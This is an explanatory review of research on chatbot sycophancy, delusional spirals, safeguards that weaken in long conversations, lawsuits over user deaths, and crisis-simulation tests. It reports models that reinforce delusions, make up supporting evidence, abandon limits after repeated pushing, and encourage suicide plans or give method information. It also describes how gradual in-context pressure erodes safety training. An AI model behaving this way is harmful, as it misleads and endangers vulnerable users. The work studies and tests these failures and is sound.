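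The resulting bias is large. In a comparison that Peart and colleagues cite, 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Companies have since tried to reduce sycophancy, with some success. Sycophancy can also be less obvious than praise. Nicholls and colleagues distinguish openly agreeing with a user from adopting the user's view of the world, which a chatbot can do while sounding cautious. For example, it might advise someone to be careful around the people spying on them.

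### An illustrative calculation

A little arithmetic shows how weak agreement could add up. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from any study.

A user starts out thinking that a fear has a 1% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99. They assume that the chatbot would agree with them 60% of the time if the fear were true and 50% of the time if it were false. Each agreeing reply then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the user should multiply the odds by 1.2 each time. After *n* agreeing replies the odds are:

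(1/99) × 1.2ⁿ

After ten replies, the user's confidence in the belief is only about 6%, but it rises to 49% after 25 replies and 99% after 50. No single reply raises it much, and the user would have trouble naming the one that convinced them.

The ratio of 1.2 is wrong. If the chatbot would have agreed nine times out of ten whether or not the fear was true, the correct ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the belief should stay at 1% however many replies the user gets. The user also counted each reply as a new opinion, although the model generated the later replies from text that included the earlier ones. Even if the first reply had justified a ratio of 1.2 and the rest had merely repeated it, the belief should have risen only to 1.2%.

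Occasional disagreement would help a lot. On the user's assumptions, a disagreeing reply has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If five of the 25 replies had disagreed, the belief would have reached about 11% instead of 49%.

### A formal model

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a fuller version of this idea. Their simulated user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50:50. In each round:

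1. The user voices an opinion, picking a side at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic one gives whichever report best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
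4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, higher than the 1.2 above. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They classed a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. A user who starts out 50% sure reaches that point once replies supporting the falsehood outnumber those against it by only 12.

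In the model, users almost never became certain of something false when the chatbot was impartial. They did so significantly more often when just one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was. The chatbot does not aim to persuade anyone. A user who leans slightly to one side early on voices that side more often, the chatbot supports it, and the lean grows. Some users become certain of the truth through the same process, with no better reason for their certainty.

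The user in the calculation above brings up the fear every time, however unlikely they think it is. If Chandra and colleagues' user began at 1%, they would voice the fear only about once in a hundred rounds, and a sycophantic chatbot would spend most of its time supporting their doubts about it. Anxious people often bring up fears they think are unlikely, so the calculation may describe them better. But it also means that sycophancy alone does not take someone from 1% to 49%, because the user has to keep returning to the subject.

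The researchers then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. These users estimated how sycophantic it was during the conversation, and they did best with an extremely sycophantic chatbot because they soon learned to discount what it said. When between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic, they remained more vulnerable than they were with an impartial chatbot. Combining the remedies did not eliminate spirals, since flattery is harder to recognise when it uses selected truths instead of inventions.

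The unwarned user is rational only in a narrow sense, because they start with a false assumption about the chatbot. The result for warned users is more surprising but has some support outside the simulation. Chandra and colleagues recount press reports about Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family. He came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, but he continued to spiral. Still, the word "cause" in the paper's title refers to what happens in the model, which cannot be used to estimate how many real users spiral.

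### Why safeguards can weaken

Companies train chatbots to respond to danger, for example by directing a suicidal user to a crisis line. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that these safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". The company explained that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

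One explanation is in-context learning, in which a model picks up patterns from the conversation itself. Safety training gives the model a general tendency, but a long conversation adds hundreds of examples of how the chatbot talks to this particular user. Nicholls and colleagues point out that people who deliberately try to break safeguards exploit this by filling the conversation with examples of the behaviour they want, or by moving towards it in small steps. A user sliding into a delusion may do something similar without meaning to.

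To measure the effect, Nicholls and colleagues had a researcher play "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. The researcher talked with GPT-5 for 116 turns. By the end, the chatbot had adopted the name Anima and claimed to be developing consciousness. The team then gave five models the same test messages, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns, or all of it. Each model processed the earlier replies as if it had written them, and human raters scored its responses to the test messages.

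GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly overall and tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did well, and intervened more strongly when the history was longer. Sometimes they took responsibility for the earlier replies so that Lee would not feel betrayed by the change of course. A long history gives a model a precedent to follow, but it is also evidence that the user is unwell, and models evidently differ in which influences them more. The experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of content, because the longer histories were also more delusional.

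Safeguards can also fail because the warning signs are far apart. Peart and colleagues wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep and loss of appetite. One version had all five in the last message, and the other spread them through the conversation. Mental health support workers decided beforehand what an adequate reply would be, and their standard was nearly the same for both versions. GPT-5.5 met it in 59% of conversations when the signs came together and in 3% when they were apart. Three other models fell to between 3% and 6%, whereas Claude Opus 5 fell only from 97% to 87%. Both versions were equally long, so length cannot explain the drop. The researchers tested the models without the extra safety software or memory of a commercial product, so a product might do better or worse.

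OpenAI has tried to make ChatGPT safer both within long conversations and across separate ones. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave desirable replies about suicide and self-harm less often as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version was more consistent. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that further changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% where the user might harm others, but it does not give the starting rates. ChatGPT can now also carry short notes about serious warning signs from one conversation to another, so memory can support a safeguard as well as reinforce a delusion.

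### Which users, and which conversations

A reply that helps one person can harm another. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) use the term "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop" for a conversation in which normally supportive behaviour strengthens the process that keeps a person ill. For example, someone who fears abandonment might ask the chatbot whether it will always be there. A warm yes would comfort many people, but it could teach this person to depend on the chatbot.

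The researchers looked for such loops in 810 simulated conversations of up to ten turns. A language model played users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed. Another model scored each reply from nine chatbots. The chatbots' concerning behaviour increased over the conversation, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis, and was less common with simulated users who had no mental health problem. But the researchers had told the simulated users to try to provoke failures, so some of the increase may have come from users pushing harder as the conversation went on.

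Their best evidence for a loop comes from a test in which they replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were safer than in an unchanged copy, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. This is good evidence that a chatbot's own words influence what it produces afterwards, but the test involved no patients, so it doesn't show how they would be affected.

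The user's history also matters. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, simulated users from real people's Reddit posts. Delusion-related language increased over 34 turns among simulated users based on people who had often posted about delusion-related experiences. Among the others, this kind of language stayed level or declined. The researchers measured language and made no clinical claims.

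Studies of this kind need to follow a whole conversation. Morrin and colleagues argue that most safety tests are wrong to judge only how the conversation ends. They compare this to offering help with drinking only to people who are already visibly jaundiced. They propose scoring every turn and asking real users afterwards how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how they slept. A person can lose sleep and withdraw from friends even when every reply looks harmless. Their paper is a viewpoint with no new data on users.

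In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who was slowly becoming psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the situation as a possible illness on day 3, six other models did so only after day 20, and four never did. As the user got worse, those four offered more emotional support, which might have looked like an improvement to someone reading a single reply. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem but never suggested that the user take a break from talking to it. Each model had only one conversation, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

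### What the loop depends on

A chatbot's design has the most influence over whether it agrees with the user, what it carries forward and whether it connects scattered warning signs. When researchers give different models identical messages, some reinforce the delusion and others resist it, so long conversations with an AI do not inevitably reinforce delusions. Nicholls and colleagues call such reinforcement a preventable failure. The variation between models counts against the claim that long conversations are intrinsically unsafe, although resisting a delusion in one script is much easier than doing so with every user.

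The user brings the original fear and decides how much weight to give the chatbot's agreement and whether to return to the subject. Illness can affect all of these. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, which would mean a ratio well over 1.2 in the calculation above. A company can warn users, but it cannot choose their starting beliefs or make them stop asking.

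The absence of other people removes one way of stopping the loop, though it does not start it. Suppose the user in the calculation, whose belief is now at 49%, tells a friend and gives the friend's disagreement a likelihood ratio of one to ten. The belief falls to about 9%. A friend can also know things the user never typed, such as why the team went to lunch early. This link has the weakest evidence, because none of these experiments compared the same conversation with and without a person who could step in. A chatbot can partly fill the friend's role by disagreeing or by urging the user to talk to someone, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on 28 of the 30 days in Sterna and colleagues' test. But the user can ignore that advice, and nobody else will know the chatbot gave it.

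## What is known about harm to users

Experiments on chatbots' replies can show that a harmful loop is possible, but finding out whether it hurts people, and how often, requires evidence about people. Single cases have drawn the most attention, though they are the weakest evidence of this kind.

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

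According to the complaint, as summarised in ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*, Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for schoolwork and to talk about the news, music and jiu-jitsu. Within months he was telling it about his anxiety. By December he had allegedly told it about suicidal thoughts, Fortune (2025) reported. His parents allege that ChatGPT answered his questions about methods, often failed to offer crisis resources, and kept talking with him after he described suicide attempts. They also allege that it isolated him from relatives who could have supported him.

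According to the complaint, as reported by Tech Policy Press, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the court, covered in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) accuses the family of quoting selectively from the chats. The company gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

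Nobody disputes that Adam confided in ChatGPT about suicide, since OpenAI's own defence relies on what he told it. The dispute is over how the replies affected him. The message counts do little to resolve it, so the transcripts matter more. The 1,275 mentions of suicide may include many that pointed him towards help, because a message that recommends a crisis line also mentions suicide. A chatbot can also refer someone to help 100 times and still give a dangerous answer the next time. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle the question either, because a recent event can still cause the death of someone who has been at risk for years.

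### The other lawsuits

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (February 2026) grouped the Raines' case with eleven others against OpenAI, although Matthew Raine opposed this. The lawyers who requested the grouping blame stored memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy and round-the-clock availability, which are much the same features as in the feedback loop. The similarity between the complaints is weaker corroboration than it looks, because the families who requested the grouping share lawyers, and those lawyers had to show that the cases were alike to have them heard together.

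By July 2026 the number of suits had reached about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Not all of them concern suicide alone. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT deluded a mentally unwell man into violence. A federal judge let the suit proceed because it did not overlap too much with a case in a state court. He did not decide whether the allegation was true.

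KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published in December 2026, describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. One of them is Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died. Habib believes ChatGPT convinced his son that someone with a character like his was bound to suffer. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) makes a self-interested but reasonable request that the public reserve judgment, on the grounds that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

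### How many deaths coincidence would produce

Even a large number of cases could not show that chatbots cause suicides, because some users would die by suicide anyway. Suppose chatbots had no effect at all. The world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, so among a billion users there would still be:

1,000,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 90,000 suicides a year, or about 1,730 a week

Some of these people would have talked to a chatbot beforehand. If one in ten had told it about their distress (an invented share), there would be 9,000 such conversations a year. If the chatbot had replied badly in one in ten of those, families would find 900 transcripts a year with an alarming reply not long before a death, even if the replies had no effect on whether anyone died.

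The calculation is rough, because chatbot users aren't representative of the world's population and the suicide rate varies a great deal with age, sex and country. It also doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. If they raised or lowered the suicide rate among users by 1%, they would cause or prevent 900 deaths a year. Prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits, and a few dozen lawsuits are compatible with either effect.

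A case can still be good evidence about one person. If a transcript shows someone hesitating, receiving encouragement and acting on it soon afterwards, coincidence is a poor explanation. A court can weigh the transcript alongside school records, medical history and testimony from friends. But a court's finding that ChatGPT had contributed to one death would not show how many others it had contributed to or prevented.

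### What patients and users report

A case series is a little better as evidence than a single case, because a clinician can see what the patients have in common. It still can't show how often the harm occurs. Sakata described a dozen patients whose psychosis grew worse after obsessive chatbot use, but nobody knows how many similar patients used chatbots just as much and stayed well.

Surveying everyone who comes to a clinic avoids part of this problem. Diel and colleagues surveyed patients at the German psychotherapy clinic this way for six months, with one questionnaire per patient. Of 197 chatbot users who answered a question about crises, 121 had used a chatbot during one, and 82 of those 121 had found it unhelpful. Yet users generally rated chatbots well for usefulness, trustworthiness and emotional understanding. Their written comments described using chatbots for information and everyday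 tasks as well as for psychological help. Chatbots may therefore have been more useful to these patients outside a crisis than during one.

The crisis result has several weaknesses. Patients decided what counted as a crisis, and "unhelpful" could mean anything from bland to dangerous. The clinic also saw only people who had gone on to seek therapy, so it missed anyone who had died and may have missed people whose crisis passed after a good conversation with a chatbot. These omissions bias the figure in opposite directions, and nobody knows which has the larger effect.

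Teenagers' own accounts are similarly mixed. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots. Posters described comfort, recognition and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also dependence, trouble at school and withdrawal from friends. Some felt guilt or grief over a companion they knew was artificial.

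The researchers searched specifically for posts about attachment and overuse, so the collection can show what kinds of experience occur but not how common they are. They also used a language model to estimate which posters were teenagers. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model was usually right when it labeled a post as a teenager's, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts.

### Company estimates

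OpenAI has data on far more people than any clinic. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning and 0.07% showed signs of possible psychosis or mania. Diel and colleagues, who reviewed research on harm, mention that the company also found signs of worryingly strong emotional attachment in some users. They caution that nobody outside OpenAI has verified the figures.

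At such low rates, even a few false alarms can greatly distort the estimate. If no users had psychosis or mania, a classifier that wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 would still produce an estimate of 0.07%. It could also miss people who never mention their symptoms, so the true rate might be higher or lower than the estimate.

Even a perfect count would measure distress, not harm caused by the chatbot. The count would be more useful if OpenAI published it regularly with the dates of its model changes, because a sudden rise after a change would be a reason to investigate. But in its February 2026 update, the company gave a new total of more than 900 million weekly users and no new estimates of distress.

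### What researchers have studied so far

Diel and colleagues' review shows that little of the research can address cause and effect. They screened 3,137 articles, included 119, and sorted them by topic and method.

| Topic | Articles | Most common kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms in general | 32 | Argument and commentary, with no new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Tests of chatbots' replies to scripted messages (18) |
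| Overreliance for thinking and study | 15 | Correlations (5) |
| Emotional dependence and problematic use | 36 | Correlations at a single point in time (19) |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Argument and theory (6) |

The best-supported harm in the review comes from overreliance, which gets less attention in public debate than some other harms. Three experiments, together with surveys and correlations, suggest that people who hand a mental task to a chatbot do worse at later tasks or remember less. It is still unclear whether such use weakens critical thinking, because results conflict. The only study of psychosis with data tested chatbots' replies, so it could not show what happened to any patient. Tests with simulated users also cannot show what happens to real people.

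There is more research on dependence, but the measurement is poor. Many researchers adapted their questionnaires from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and some of these scales do not separate emotional attachment from heavy practical use. In one survey of 1,000 users, 76% were classed as mildly to moderately dependent. A share that high probably includes a lot of ordinary habit. The reviewers also point out that nobody has checked such scales against clinical diagnoses.

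Most of these studies find that people who depend on chatbots tend to be lonelier, more anxious or more depressed. This could mean that chatbots make people unhappy, or that unhappy people turn to chatbots. The only study in this group that followed people over time surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice, and its results favour the second explanation. Earlier anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. However, two surveys can easily miss a harm that develops quickly, and an average across thousands of adolescents can hide serious harm to a few. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers which found that loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other.

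The reviewers also deliberately left out articles about benefits, so they warn readers not to conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits. They included preprints and did not grade the quality of individual studies.

### Trials of chatbot use

A randomised trial can separate cause from coincidence because chance decides which condition each user gets, whatever their state of mind. In a joint trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or the user's choice). The team registered its research questions in advance and paid participants $100 for completing the study, according to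 OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. By the end of the month, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial cannot show that the chatbot caused either change, because it had no group that went without one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both.

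The trial does allow a fair comparison between formats and topics. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. All these differences were tiny. The coefficients for loneliness were 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the researchers tested enough combinations that a few may have reached significance by chance.

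The most widely quoted result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the month, and showed more problematic use. The length of daily use was not randomised, because participants could continue past the five minutes. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but doesn't account for anything that happened during the trial. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

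The trial also provides little evidence about the kind of use in the lawsuits. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, whereas some of the people in Moore and colleagues' chat logs exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. The trial participants' average age was 40, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. A trial of this size also could not rule out rare disasters. Even if none of the 981 participants had suffered a serious crisis, the 3/*n* rule for test records with no failures would exclude only rates above about 1 in 330.

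Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied how using a chatbot changes whom people want to talk to. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to share it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The 944 people in the final analysis rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one afterwards, whichever partner they had originally chosen.

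The same researchers reanalysed data from the 28-day trial and found a similar shift in participants' preferences from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. This is relevant to the concern that chatbots draw users away from people who might notice a problem. However, the stated preferences don't show that participants saw less of their friends. The human partners in the experiments were also strangers recruited for the study, and an AI that compares well with a stranger in a five-minute conversation may compare less well with a friend or relative.

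Trials have also found benefits, mostly with purpose-built products. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish at several institutions, found that participants reported better wellbeing. When researchers asked what the app had been like, 58% said, unprompted, that their overall wellbeing had improved. The researchers could not rule out that some of the benefit came from taking part and feeling supported, regardless of the app's content. Trials of therapy chatbots in which clinicians read the messages have also had promising results, but they test a supervised service.

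These benefits may shrink outside a trial. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, notes that people use self-directed digital mental health tools much less in ordinary life than in research. It adds that trials of specialised chatbots don't explain why people confide in general-purpose ones. General-purpose chatbots weren't designed as treatment, so a good result for Flourish is little evidence of how they affect the people who confide in them.

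### A study that could separate cause from coincidence

A trial that assigned some people to use chatbots and others to avoid them would have to be very large to detect a difference in suicides. At a base rate of 9 per 100,000, a one-year trial would need about 260,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the suicide rate at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 18 million in each group. Keeping that many people away from chatbots for a year would be impossible because many would use them anyway.

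Smaller trials could measure more common outcomes, such as suicidal thoughts, lost sleep or emergency visits. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) calls for independent trials of widely used chatbots, with enough participants to detect harm, and for a public register where patients, relatives and clinicians can report adverse events, as they can for medicines. A register would make cases known sooner and might reveal an unsuspected pattern. But without a comparison group, it couldn't show whether chatbot use contributed to a death or only coincided with it, so researchers would still have to test any pattern it revealed.

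Researchers could not ethically assign vulnerable people to heavy chatbot use, so a cohort study would be more realistic than an experiment. They would recruit people before they became heavy users, record their mood, sleep, chatbot use and major life events every week, and, with consent, link these answers to medical records. They could then compare each person's heavy and light weeks, which would remove the influence of stable factors such as a family history of psychosis. The weekly records would also show whether mood tended to fall before or after chatbot use rose. Some event could still cause both changes, so outages would be a useful check because they reduce use for reasons unrelated to anyone's mood, although they rarely last long enough to show more than a short-term effect.

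Operators could run the most powerful study, since they can release a change to some users before others. An operator could give a new safeguard to a random 100 million users and leave another 100 million with the existing version for a year. At the same base rate, each group would have about 9,000 suicides, and the study could detect a difference as small as about 4%. The operator would need users' consent and a way to link accounts to death records, which would be difficult across dozens of countries and would shrink the sample. The study wouldn't measure the overall effect of chatbots on suicide, but a regulator deciding what to require may find it more useful to know whether the safeguard saved lives.

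## How chatbots respond in simulated crises

Studies of real users are slow, and no researcher could ethically send a suicidal person to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. Many researchers therefore simulate a person in crisis and examine the chatbot's replies. This can't show how many people chatbots harm, but it makes products easier to compare because researchers can test each one with the same simulated user.

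### How the tests work

Clinicians usually write or review the scenarios. One might describe a depressed 15-year-old who has stopped taking her medication, and set out what a safe reply would include. In the simplest tests, researchers send the chatbot a single message. Longer tests may follow a fixed script, which makes comparison easier but means that the "user" barely responds to what the chatbot says. Alternatively, a second language model plays the user. It receives a profile, an aim and some facts to reveal during the conversation, and writes each message in response to the chatbot. This is more realistic, but no two conversations are exactly alike.

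People can score a few dozen conversations by hand. To score thousands, researchers give another model the transcripts and a scoring guide, and ideally compare a sample of its scores with clinicians' scores.

### The first tests

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist in Boston, played three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots. He praised the chatbots for their support and pressed each to approve six bad ideas. By his count they endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, though his tables add up to 20. All ten opposed trying cocaine, but nine approved when a depressed girl wanted to stay in her room for a month and talk to no humans. Three supported her wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently without recognising a euphemism for suicide. ChatGPT and Gemini endorsed one idea each, and the companion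 chatbot Nomi endorsed five. The sample was small and hand-picked, and Clark played every user and devised the scoring himself.

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, used a better design and found a similar gap between general-purpose and companion chatbots. Two paediatricians scored 75 conversations with 25 chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote each response. They judged 83.3% of the general-purpose chatbots' responses appropriate, compared with 22.2% of the companion chatbots'.

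Later models respond much better to plain statements of suicidal thoughts. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Every chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation, 99.7% of the time in its first reply. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* also reports significant improvement in responses to explicit statements. However, Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Nepal and colleagues' simulated users disclosed their suicidal thoughts in the first message, which is probably the easiest case.

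### Thoughts of suicide and plans for it

A person with suicidal thoughts may wish to be dead without having a specific plan. Planning begins when they start to settle on a means or a time. Clinicians treat the move from suicidal thoughts to planning as a change in kind that calls for a much more urgent response. The person may also go from wanting a chatbot to agree that life is hopeless to wanting practical information from it.

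Researchers at Singapore's media and technology regulator and a colleague from the research group FAR.AI built a test around this distinction, described in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026). A language model played six characters, from a girl of 13 to a widow of 68, each at both stages. It held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with Replika, three characters on Character.AI and four general-purpose chatbots, using their ordinary public interfaces. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, or "red flags", such as agreeing with a user's hopelessness or discouraging professional care. A reply could receive more than one flag.

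Companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. Much of the general-purpose average comes from Grok 4.3, which averaged 12.0, the same as Replika. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. The label "companion" or "general-purpose" is therefore a poor guide to how a particular product will behave.

When the user had a plan, GPT-5.5 improved, from 3.0 red flags to 1.3, which suggests that it was trained to respond to explicit danger. Replika got worse, going from 6.0 to 18.0, and so did Grok, from 8.9 to 15.1. In 170 of the 240 companion-app conversations about planning, the chatbot made suicide sound peaceful or normal, encouraged the plan, or gave information about methods. Companion apps treated the crisis as urgent or gave details of outside help in only 17.9% of these conversations, compared with 96.7% for the general-purpose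 chatbots.

Recognising a crisis did not ensure a safe response. By GPT-5.4's scoring, Grok recognised the danger in 85% of conversations, but its replies raised five or more red flags in 82.5%. Some of its worst replies were tender, treating an old woman's wish to die as understandable and offering her company at any hour.

The averages need careful interpretation because the scoring gives a dismissive reply the same weight as dangerous information. The six experts who checked the scoring guide rated its definitions but not how GPT-5.4 applied them. GPT-5.4 might have favoured GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company, but Claude, a competitor's product, had the lowest average. The difference between 1.4 and 15.1 is also too large to result from slightly lenient or harsh scoring.

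### Teenagers who push back

Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, studied what happens when a teenager resists. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about dangers such as self-harm and abuse, requests for diagnoses or medication advice, and attachment to the chatbot. A model played the teenager. To see what difference resistance made, the researchers copied the conversation at a chosen point and continued each copy differently. For example, if the chatbot suggested telling a parent, the teenager agreed in one copy and refused in the other.

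The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 models. In half, the models had no special instructions. In the other half, hidden instructions stated that the user was between 13 and 17 and directed the model to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid emotional dependence.

The overall failure rate was 43.3% without these instructions and 24.9% with them. The researchers scored each model on 22 criteria, and a model failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. The rates are therefore closer to a worst case than to an average, and they are not shares of conversations. With the instructions, models' failure rates ranged from 7.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, at its highest reasoning setting, to 43.6% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash.

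The instructions worked best against behaviour they named. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But models still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, the same rate as without the instructions. It seems much easier to get a model to avoid something than to act on what a teenager only hints at. Operators also have to know, or guess, that a user is a teenager before they can apply such instructions.

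Without the instructions, chatbots broke some limits more often when the simulated teenager kept pressing. Failures rose by 11.8 percentage points for the limit on diagnosing mental illness and 11.9 for the limit on helping with substance misuse. In one conversation, a simulated 16-year-old with nightmares asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 about post-traumatic stress disorder. The chatbot first explained that it could not diagnose anyone. After several more requests, and a complaint that it was sending the teenager away, it answered that the disorder was likely.

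The reasoning produced before each reply was saved for nine of the models, and it offers a clue to why they failed. When the reasoning did not mention the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but did not plan every required step, 58% failed. When it planned every required step, 14% failed, although those may have been the easier cases. In 6% of cases, a model identified the risk but deliberately omitted or postponed a required step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help.

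Nepal and colleagues tested more directly how chatbots respond when a user refuses help. Their simulated user turned down every recommendation of outside help, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. Neither approach is clearly right. The Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked once the subject had changed. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from getting it, though persuading someone to accept help depends largely on understanding that.

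### The same model in an app and through a developer interface

Many tests, including these last two, access the model through a developer interface (API), which other companies use to build the model into their own products. When someone uses the ChatGPT or Claude app instead, the operator may add hidden instructions and filters.

In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, measured the difference. They put 30 questions about suicide to five models, 100 times each by both routes, for 30,000 answers in all. Clinicians had already rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be. For the six most dangerous questions, the models answered directly 24.8% of the time through the developer interface and 4.6% of the time in the consumer apps. The results for each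 model vary far more:

| Model | Direct answers through the developer interface | Direct answers in the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 48.2% | 0% |
| Grok | 43.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 5.8% |

For Claude, Grok and Llama, the app evidently provides most of the protection. Gemini's app made little difference. ChatGPT answered these questions slightly more often in the app, mostly because of one question. OpenAI and Meta do not publish their apps' hidden instructions, so outsiders can't tell exactly what causes the differences.

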